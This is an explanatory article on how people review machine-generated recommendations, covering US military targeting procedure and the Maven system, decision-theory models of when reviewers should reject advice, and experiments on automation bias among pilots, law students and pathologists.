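# Human Review of Machine-Generated Recommendations and the Cognitive Biases That Distort It

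## What reviewers of machine recommendations do

In human review of machine recommendations, software called a decision-support system proposes an action, and a person, the reviewer, decides whether it goes ahead. The reviewer can approve the recommendation, reject it or send it back before anyone acts on it. Hospitals use this kind of review to read scans, welfare agencies to look for fraud, police forces to match faces, and armies to choose what to attack. Software companies use it when they require approval before an AI agent deletes a file or spends money.

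Organisations keep a reviewer mainly because a person might catch the software's mistakes, and because someone has to be accountable for the result. Experimental findings differ on how many of these mistakes reviewers catch, with people accepting bad advice in some experiments and rejecting good advice in others.

The stakes are clearest in military targeting. A target list is a set of people, buildings or objects proposed for attack, usually with a priority and supporting intelligence. ISMLLW's *Targeting* (2017), the slides of a talk for the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, includes a sample entry. The target is an enemy headquarters in a conflict around Tripoli, and the proposed weapon is a Mk-82, a 500-pound bomb. The intelligence comes from informants and intercepted signals. The aim is to disrupt the enemy's command so that its forces find it harder to attack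 civilians. The collateral-damage level is 5, at which planners have to estimate casualties. The entry gives two numbers, apparently those estimates, of 250 for the day and 12 for the night. It permits an attack only at night.

A reviewer can approve this entry, reject it, ask for better intelligence, or approve it with a condition. Here the condition matters more than the approval, because if the two numbers are casualty estimates, the night-only rule removes about 95 percent of the expected harm.

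A person could have compiled that entry without a machine, but a decision-support system would typically add an image and a score. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study of military software commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of a vehicle that software identifies, with 85 percent confidence, as a threatening enemy battle tank. The same output recommends long-range artillery. The reviewer then has a location, an image, a confidence score and a recommended weapon. The score is hard to use without knowing how often the software has been right at 85 percent confidence, in this terrain, against an enemy who may be setting out decoys.

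### How a recommendation reaches the reviewer

Long before a tank appears on a reviewer's screen, someone has chosen which data to collect. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its targeting software in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A reviewer cannot easily tell what those sources failed to cover.

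Software then searches the data for candidates by looking for shapes in images or patterns of behaviour. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme that reportedly scored Pakistani phone users by how closely their calls and travel resembled those of couriers for terrorist groups. Any such system needs a threshold above which a score counts as suspicious. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many people reach the reviewer, and everyone who scores below it is excluded without human review.

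The candidates are then ranked by score or by military value, and an interface shows some of the evidence for each. The reviewer decides, someone acts, and someone may or may not check the result afterwards. Militaries do assess their strikes, but much of that work concerns whether the weapon worked and whether to attack again, so destroying the wrong building can count as a success on both points.

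How much a reviewer can verify depends on the kind of output. Nadibaidze and colleagues distinguish descriptive, predictive and prescriptive systems. A reviewer can often check a description ("this is a tank") against the picture, but can't confirm a prediction that a man belongs to an armed group by looking at a photograph. A prescription usually contains both a description and a prediction.

People can be present at every stage and still have little to decide. Analysts label the training images, an engineer sets the threshold, another analyst confirms the box around the vehicle, an officer picks a weapon from a ranked list, and a commander approves. Each relies on the work of the one before. The ICRC study warns that a single system could go further and merge tasks that separate people used to do, until the only human role left is to approve or refuse a finished plan. The reviewer would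 then be judging whether to trust the system rather than assessing the vehicle. For this reason, Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that having a human "in the loop", as such a reviewer is usually described, does not guarantee any particular quality of judgement.

Merging steps can prevent errors, since each handover between people is a chance to miscopy a coordinate. It becomes a problem when the last reviewer has no evidence apart from the recommendation, or has other evidence but no time or authority to act on it.

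### The steps of military targeting

American military doctrine divides the review of a planned target among several offices. Two documents from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, give the fullest public account of the process. *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016) gives instructions for developing targets, and *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the general doctrine. Both predate the wide use of AI in this work, and individual commands may adapt the process.

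Any command, military service or intelligence agency can start the process by nominating an entity as a possible target. Staff check the file and, if it is incomplete, return it with an explanation.

In the next step, vetting, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency examine nine elements of the file, including the target's identity, location, function, significance and sources. Each agency votes to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur (with reasons) or abstain. Abstention is for agencies that have no expertise or reporting of their own on the target. If an agency doesn't respond, staff may not record an abstention and must tell the commander or the validating officer that the agency did not vote. Agencies normally have ten working days to vet a batch of about twenty targets, and 48 hours in urgent cases.

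Vetters vote only on whether the description of a target is accurate. An agency can concur that a building is a headquarters even if it strongly opposes bombing it, because that objection is considered in the next step.

The two documents differ on how much vetting matters. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction of 2016 lets commanders skip it but advises against doing so because of the added risk. The Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine of 2018 calls it optional and reserves it for targets with a high risk of misidentification or with both civilian and military uses. The argument for this limit is that vetting everything would overload the agencies and take attention from the hard cases. The concern about attention is fair, but the limit requires someone to know in advance which targets are likely to be misidentified, so a mistake nobody suspects would go unvetted. Even when the agencies do vet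 a target, their answers do not bind the commander.

Validation is the legal and operational review. A military lawyer advises whether the target is lawful under the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a senior officer decides whether it also serves the commander's objectives. Valid targets go onto a target list, some with restrictions such as being struck only at night. Hospitals, schools and other protected sites belong on a separate no-strike list. When planners match weapons to targets, they also estimate the collateral damage and may change the weapon or the time of the strike to reduce it.

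Finally, the commander approves a prioritised list of targets. The list often has more targets than the available aircraft and missiles can strike, so staff draw a line where they expect resources to run out. The 2018 doctrine warns commanders that removing one target may undermine the effect of the whole list. Commanders therefore need some justification for rejecting a target, but not for approving one.

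A recommendation can be wrong in a different way at each of these steps. A target may be misidentified, correctly identified but unlawful to attack, or lawful to attack at night but not at noon. A reviewer at one step is poorly placed to catch the errors that arise at another. Targets of opportunity, which are found during the current day's operations, go through a faster version of the whole process.

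### What Maven does in the chain

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use software to sort drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner, and the project produced the Maven Smart System, a single map-based program for intelligence and targeting.

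Maven's users see live drone or satellite images in which software has drawn a yellow box around a possible target. According to CSIS, analysts confirm or correct the label. A user can then select the target, get a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the effects, all within the program. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a history of the system's development, adds that Maven sends each request up the chain of command, where people decide whether to approve it, and returns the case to analysts afterwards to assess the damage.

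There is a strong case that Maven reduces drudgery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, told an interviewer that before such tools, analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Probasco found that in exercises, an army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. If software gathers the data, those 20 people could in principle examine each target more closely than anyone could before, but they could also process more targets. Army leaders were hoping for a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target, which would leave each member of a 20-person cell 72 seconds per decision if they split the work evenly.

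Every US combatant command was using Maven by September 2026, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The system had its largest test in the American air campaign against Iran that began in February. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also put the number of Maven users above 50,000. Breaking Defense reported that the campaign lasted 38 days, which works out to an average of about 340 targets a day. In batches of twenty, those targets would fill 17 vetting sessions a day. However, many may have been vetted years earlier as part of standing war plans, and others may have skipped vetting, as doctrine allows. The public figures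 do not separate these groups.

They also do not include an error rate. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Some errors still become known because of the harm they cause. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the bombing of a primary school in Minab that killed over 170 people, though a wrong strike does not by itself show which step in the process failed.

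The human role can shrink further. A Palantir representative described to the defence publisher Janes software that sends a target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so that the pilot need only confirm it by releasing the missile. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, also reports trials in which a soldier approved targets on a phone or tablet. A person is in the loop in both cases, but whether the pilot can tell a good target from a bad one depends on what else the display shows. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, make the related legal point that software which identifies and nominates targets, as Israel's Lavender reportedly did in Gaza, can constrain the human decision even though it never fires a weapon.

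### A scan and a risk score

When a radiologist reads a mammogram, software may have already circled a spot and rated it suspicious. The radiologist can examine the whole image, including the parts the software left unmarked, and often the patient's earlier scans. The radiologist can then dismiss the spot or call the patient back for more tests. If the patient has a biopsy, the result shows within weeks whether the spot is cancer. A cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed may not be found until years later.

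A benefits official reviewing a fraud score usually has little evidence to check it against. The score may be just a number or a colour, and the file may contain nothing that suggests fraud or rules it out. The official can open an investigation or let the claim pass. An investigation usually produces some evidence of whether the claim was fraudulent, but claims that pass rarely get a second look, so an official who wrongly clears a fraudster may never find out. Similarly, a military commander who rejects a recommended target seldom learns for certain what it was.

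### Four outcomes, and the errors behind them

A recommendation is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either approves or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The example here is a vehicle that software has labelled an enemy tank.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Right approved: forces strike a real tank | Right rejected: a real tank escapes |
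| **Recommendation is wrong** | Wrong approved: forces strike a civilian lorry | Wrong rejected: the lorry drives on |

Human review is useful when a reviewer rejects a wrong recommendation (the bottom right-hand cell), and how often that happens depends on how well reviewers detect errors. The drawback is that reviewers may also reject correct recommendations (the top right-hand cell). A reviewer who rejected everything would never approve a wrong target, but would be useless because they would also reject every correct one.

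Acting on a wrong recommendation is a commission error. Missing something because the machine did not flag it, like the tumour outside the circle, is an omission error. The table leaves out omission errors because in these cases no recommendation reached the reviewer. The radiologist reads the entire image and so has a chance to prevent omission errors, but someone who only approves or rejects what comes up on the screen has hardly any.

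Over-reliance means accepting machine output more readily than its quality warrants, and under-reliance means accepting it less readily than its quality warrants. Neither is visible in a single case. A reviewer who approves 99 recommendations out of 100 may not be paying attention, or the software may be very good.

Three tendencies recur in explanations of why reviewers err. Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks, including what a machine has just suggested. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine, even though it is better than the alternative. The first two can compound each other. The ICRC observes that over-reliance is a particular danger when the output matches what the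 user expected to see.

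## How much a human check can add

The effect of human review on a list of recommendations depends on three numbers. The base rate of error is the share of recommendations that are wrong before review. The detection rate is the share of those wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. The agreement rate, the share of all recommendations that the reviewer approves, is easier to record because nobody needs to know which recommendations were wrong, but it is a poor guide to the quality of the review.

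Suppose software recommends 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 60 percent of the wrong targets and 10 percent of the right ones. Reviewer B rejects 20 percent of the wrong targets and 2 percent of the right ones. Reviewer C checks each target against the same faulty data the software used, as has happened in real targeting. C therefore has no reason to doubt the wrong targets and rejects none of them, but still rejects 10 percent of the right ones for other reasons, such as a blurred image.

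| | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets rejected (of 10) | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Right targets rejected (of 90) | 0 | 9 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 85% | 96% | 91% |
| Share of approved targets that is wrong | 10% | 4.7% | 8.3% | 11% |

B agrees with the machine far more often than A does and lets through twice as many wrong targets. C's list is worse than the one the software produced, even though a person has confirmed every target on it. Rejecting targets at random would leave the share of errors at 10 percent, so review improves a list only if the detection rate exceeds the false rejection rate.

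Review can remove wrong targets from a list and still do more harm than good, because it can also reject valid ones. A leaves 4 wrong targets and rejects 9 valid ones, for a total of 13 mistakes, compared with 9.8 for B and 10 with no review. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, A's review would be worse than none and B's only slightly better. A's review becomes better than none once a missed error is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false rejection, and better than B's once it is more than 1.8 times as bad. Few people would put the ratio that low when a missed error means bombing a civilian lorry.

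### When a reviewer should reject

Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study decisions based on ambiguous evidence, turns this trade-off into a rule. The reviewer should reject a recommendation when the evidence is more than *k* times likelier if the recommendation is wrong than if it is right, where

*k* = (P(right) × cost of a false rejection) / (P(wrong) × cost of a missed error)

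P(right) and P(wrong) are the probabilities before the reviewer looks at the evidence. The rule follows from comparing the expected harm of approving with that of rejecting. Approval does harm only if the recommendation is wrong, and rejection only if it is right, and *k* is the point where the two expected harms are equal. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) gives a general version in which each harm is the difference in value between deciding correctly and deciding incorrectly.

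If 10 of every 100 targets are wrong, and wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting are equally bad, *k* is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. If the picture of a supposed tank shows a canvas cover, and such covers are four times as common on lorries mistaken for tanks as on real tanks, the chance that the label is wrong rises from 10 percent to about 31 percent. The reviewer should still approve, because 4 is less than 9.

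If a missed error is 100 times as bad as a false rejection, *k* falls to 0.09 and the reviewer should reject the same vehicle. The reviewer should approve a target only if the evidence is at least 11 times as likely if the recommendation is right as if it is wrong, so finding nothing wrong with the file is no longer enough.

The same ratio of harms changes the assessment of A's review. If a false rejection counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed error as 100, approving the whole list causes 1,000 units. B's review reduces that to about 802 and A's to 409, but rejecting all 100 targets would cause only 90. Although A's review prevents more than half of the harm, the army would still do better to discard the list or send it back for better intelligence.

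One can also apply the rule in reverse to infer how cautious a reviewer is. If the strength of the evidence follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, as the theory usually assumes, A behaves as if *k* were about 2.2 and B as if it were about 5.8. Given the 10 percent error rate, A treats a missed error as roughly four times as bad as a false rejection, and B treats it as about 1.6 times as bad. A is also somewhat better at telling right from wrong. If A rejected only 2 percent of the right targets, as B does, A would still catch about 30 percent of the wrong ones. Most of the gap between the two reviewers therefore comes from how willing they are to reject.

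### Justified reliance and bias

A reviewer who follows the rule will sometimes approve a wrong recommendation. If wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting are equally harmful, approving the vehicle under the canvas cover is the right decision, even though the recommendation will be wrong about three times in ten. A commission error alone therefore doesn't show automation bias. The reviewer is biased if they skip evidence that was worth checking, overestimate how often the machine is right, or set a threshold that doesn't match the harm each kind of error would do.

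Researchers have often ignored this difference and defined appropriate reliance as accepting the machine's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that this definition leads to contradictions. When people with AI help do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet in several such experiments, most of the lost performance came from accepting the AI's mistakes, which looks like relying on it too much.

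Their alternative starts with the cases in which the person's own answer differs from the machine's. The reliance level is the share of these cases in which the person chooses the machine's answer. The appropriate level is the one an ideal decision-maker would reach if they knew how likely each answer was to be right, given the available information.

A reviewer can have the right reliance level and still decide badly. For example, if the ideal decision-maker would side with the machine in 12 of 20 disagreements, a reviewer might also side with it 12 times, but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the resulting loss discrimination loss and measure it as the gap between the reviewer's score and the best score possible at the same reliance level. Reliance loss is the gap between that best score and the best score possible at any reliance level.

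Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to improve the results because they made people rely too much on the AI. The participants did rely on it too much, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so telling people to trust the AI less would hardly have helped. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers, because the people were so much worse at the task than the machine.

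To apply the framework, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without the machine. Someone who sees only a finished recommendation may never form their own answer.

### How much of the outcome is due to the reviewer

Even a reviewer who follows the rule perfectly may have little influence on what happens. Douer and Meyer measure that influence using entropy, a mathematical measure of uncertainty written as *H*. If *Y* is the machine's classification (target or not) and *Z* is the final decision (attack or not), then

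human responsibility = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The denominator is how uncertain the decision is to someone who knows nothing about the case. The numerator is how uncertain it remains once that person learns the machine's classification. Responsibility is 0 if the reviewer always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the decision is unrelated to the machine's output.

If the software picked its 100 targets from 1,000 vehicles and nobody attacks the other 900, A's responsibility score is about 15 percent, B's 5 percent and C's 10 percent. C scores higher than B despite making the list worse, because any change to the machine's list, even a mistaken one, raises the score. The measure is useful for finding reviewers who have almost no influence, but a high score is not evidence of good judgement.

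Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon that finds and classifies targets but needs an operator's approval to fire. They assumed the operator is rational, knows how reliable the machine is, and sees different features of each object from the ones the machine uses. The operator's responsibility fell below 20 percent when the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. The operator could overrule the machine at any time but seldom had good reason to. An operator who weighed the consequences very differently from the machine's designers would overrule it more, and then responsibility could reach 40 to 50 percent even with a machine three times as good.

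People do not behave quite like this rational operator. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ran two laboratory experiments in which participants sorted items with help from systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much influence the participants had. However, participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system to help them overruled it too often, and so had more influence than they should have.

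A court or an army may hold the operator fully responsible for a strike that, by the weapon model's measure, the machine almost entirely determined.

### Comparing people, machines and both together

These theories predict that reviewers will add most when they are good at the task themselves and have information the machine lacks. In the largest test, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

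On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The second comparison is demanding because an organisation may not know beforehand which of the two will do better. Results also varied widely between experiments.

The results depended partly on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as reviewers do, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

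Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with the same interface and the same AI accuracy of 73 percent. On photographs of birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

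The AI systems in these experiments are old, and few of them were generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find 420 papers and extract the results, and found the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of the better of the person or the AI working alone. Leaving out the experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

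People can do worse than the machine by distrusting it as well as by trusting it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions on skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and other subjects. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time if it was right, and 20 percent of the time if it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but mostly they kept their own answer.

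Berger and colleagues then recombined the data to simulate another procedure, in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, although it needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people who had seen the advice. The gains elsewhere outweighed this loss because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. On these figures, the loss would outweigh the gains if accepting a wrong answer did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The procedure could therefore be the worse choice for a target list, even though it is more accurate overall.

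### Reviewing default judgments

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, found that people and AI together did slightly better than either alone. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment. The Superior Court of Los Angeles gets as many as 30,000 such requests a year in debt cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. The court should have refused outright in 4 percent of them and reduced the amount in 10 percent, and 32 percent contained errors that the creditor should have corrected first. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to bar a judgment.

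The team then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. It checks a case against seven legal requirements and quotes the passages in the file that support each answer. Sixty-six law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. Averaged across the requirements, those who had it were right 5.3 percentage points more often, and they worked 25.9 percent faster.

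The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement. In the earlier experiments, adding a person when the assistant was already more accurate usually made the results worse. In this one, students with the assistant beat it on six of the seven requirements, by one to three points. These margins were too small to be statistically significant, but the students at least did not make the results worse. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided.

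The quotations may explain the difference, since checking a quoted payment date is quicker than finding it in 55 pages of filings. Worledge and colleagues did not test a version without quotations, so this is a guess.

There can also be little data on the errors that matter most. Only 11 requests had defects serious enough that they should have failed. Students without the assistant rejected 73 percent of these and students with it rejected 82 percent, a difference of one request. The fall in false rejections, from 18 to 9 percent of sound requests, is better supported because there were far more sound requests. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Court staff have less time but more experience, so the assistant could help them either more or less than it helped the students.

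### What happens as systems improve

If the software improves but the reviewer does not, the reviewer rejects more correct recommendations for each error caught. The table applies Reviewer A's rates to 10,000 recommendations.

| Base rate of error | Errors caught | Correct recommendations rejected | Correct ones rejected per error caught | *k* if a missed error costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
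| 10% | 600 | 900 | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 60 | 990 | 16.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 6 | 999 | 166.5 | 9.99 |

At an error rate of 0.1 percent, A's review does more harm than good even if a missed error is 100 times as harmful as a false rejection. A should respond by demanding stronger evidence before rejecting a recommendation. With the same ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, A would then reject about 1 percent of the correct ones and catch about 23 percent of the wrong ones, and the review would again do more good than harm. A falling detection rate can therefore result from a sensible response to a better machine, as well as from people's tendency to overlook things they rarely see.

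The errors that remain may also be harder for people to catch. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model now well behind the best, on questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deception. The AI answered 68.9 percent of the questions correctly, while the majority answer of several participants was correct 49.9 percent of the time. Using the human answer when the AI was unsure raised the score to only 69.3 percent, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

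The AI was wrong and the human answer right in only 8.9 percent of cases. Those cases were hard to find because the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers on the questions where its confidence was lowest. This helped people substantially when the AI had been right but made no clear difference when it had been wrong.

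The participants were members of the public, and experts might have caught more. In one set of questions about deception, the participants scored slightly higher than the AI. They were good at noticing manipulation, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. A reviewer can still be useful alongside a much better machine if the two tend to make different mistakes. For a target list, a reviewer who only looks again at the drone picture will probably make the same mistake as the software, but one who can telephone someone near the building might catch it.

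A lower error rate does not necessarily mean fewer errors. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, and if one percent of those had been wrong, that would have been over 130 wrong targets. An army that responds to cutting its error rate to a tenth by attacking ten times as many targets will hit as many wrong ones as before, and its reviewers will have to search ten times as many cases to find them.

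## Automation bias and how it arises

A reviewer's chance of catching a wrong recommendation depends heavily on what they look at before approving it. Someone identifying a vehicle from a drone picture without a machine's help would have to look for tracks, a turret and a gun barrel, and might check what else was on the road. Automation bias occurs when the reviewer relies on a machine's label, such as "tank", in place of that search. They either never look for evidence against the label or look at it without taking it in, and then approve the strike.

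Omission errors can arise in a similar way when the reviewer relies on the absence of a label. If the software has not drawn a box around a vehicle, the reviewer may assume that nothing there is worth examining.

Many studies of automation bias do not measure how the same or similar people perform without the machine, which makes the error rates they report hard to interpret.

### The first experiments

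Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people working with and without an automated aid in an experiment published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*. It did much to establish the idea of automation bias. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes the design. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a marker on a moving target with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computerised aid that indicated when to respond and which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

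The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 41 percent of these events, compared with 3 percent for students without it. In another six events, the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these recommendations 65 percent of the time, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Students with the aid did better overall than students without it (88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7), although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about modern cockpits. Students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 it got wrong. The aid therefore did more good than harm unless a mistake on one of those 12 events was at least 1.8 times as bad as a mistake on one of the others.

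Professional pilots were no more careful. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator and found that they missed about 55 percent of the events that the automation failed to flag. All the pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. About two-thirds of the pilots later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. Reviewers who are asked afterwards what they checked may also give sincere but wrong answers.

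### Saving effort

The simplest explanation is that accepting a recommendation takes less effort than checking it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 online workers in the United States. The participants checked carbon-emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures and included deliberate errors. Some participants could reject a figure with a click, while others also had to type in the correct one.

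Those who had to type rejected fewer of the wrong figures, as the effort explanation predicts. But they also rejected fewer of the right ones, so their accuracy was no lower, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent for the others. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work made people less willing to reject a suggestion but no worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. That reluctance could still make the review of a target list worse, because a missed error there does far more harm than a false rejection.

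Laziness cannot account for all the mistakes. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, although it was only 75 pence. The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82 percent of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31 percent of those that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. Many who missed that last kind probably didn't know enough to see the problem. Since everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, Beck and colleagues could not tell how many of these mistakes people would have made without them.

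### Trust and responsibility

Another explanation is learned trust. People have good reason to check a machine less once it has proved reliable, but they may end up checking it too little.

The evidence that automation bias arises from too much trust in the machine is mixed. Students in Skitka's study followed the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy, estimating that it was right about 82 percent of the time when it was actually right 94 percent of the time. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and found that this had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven.

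General attitudes seemed to matter more than these first impressions. About 1,230 of Beck and colleagues' participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Skitka also found that students who thought the aid gave more bad instructions were less likely to follow the bad ones. It is unclear whether this belief came first, since students who checked the aid would also have noticed more of its mistakes.

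People may also feel that the machine has taken over part of the job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have often seen it in groups, whose members tend to work less hard than they would alone. In the flight experiment, students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66).

People who share responsibility with a machine might also leave the checking to each other. Skitka tested this in a second experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, each with a pilot and a co-pilot who helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many errors as the students working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not help either. An army that requires two officers to approve a target may therefore get less than two full checks, especially if both officers start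 from the same recommendation and the second is busy with something else.

### Looking without noticing

Someone who wants to save effort, or trusts the machine, might not look at the other evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argue that people can also look at it and fail to take it in. They explain automation bias largely in terms of attention. A person with several things to do pays less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling. They may still look at the right gauge, but with too little attention to notice that it contradicts the machine.

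In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. After a series of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Some participants accepted it without checking the readings that would have exposed the mistake, and others accepted it even after opening all the readings they needed.

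Other experiments tested what people do when they cannot miss a conflict between the computer and other evidence. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. In 18 versions of the story, the students learned how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. On average they showed no preference for the computer and mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Similar experiments about a car and a nuclear reactor also found no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look at other evidence, rather than because they see it and give it too little weight.

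That conclusion is compatible with Manzey's, because Skitka's students read a description that spelled out the conflict, whereas Manzey's participants had to notice it themselves. A reviewer can fail by not opening the drone picture, or by opening it and seeing only what the label led them to expect. Software that records which files a reviewer opened can detect only the first failure.

In the reactor scenario, students also showed a preference for action, tending to follow whichever source, the computer or the gauges, indicated a shutdown. Such a preference could look like automation bias, since decision-support systems usually recommend action. But the finding may not apply to targeting, because shutting down a reactor is the cautious choice and approving a strike is not.

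### Wrong advice to doctors

Medicine provides a harder test, because doctors know the work and have reason to get it right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories use this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The experts judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with estimates from a real AI system. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

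The AI made their estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with time pressure it fell from 15.3 to 12.2.

Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of automation bias using the 25 percent threshold that one method of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7 percent), an expert who had been on the right side of the threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, an expert followed it from the wrong side to the right one. By this measure, following the AI across the threshold did slightly more harm than good, even though the experts' estimates had improved on average.

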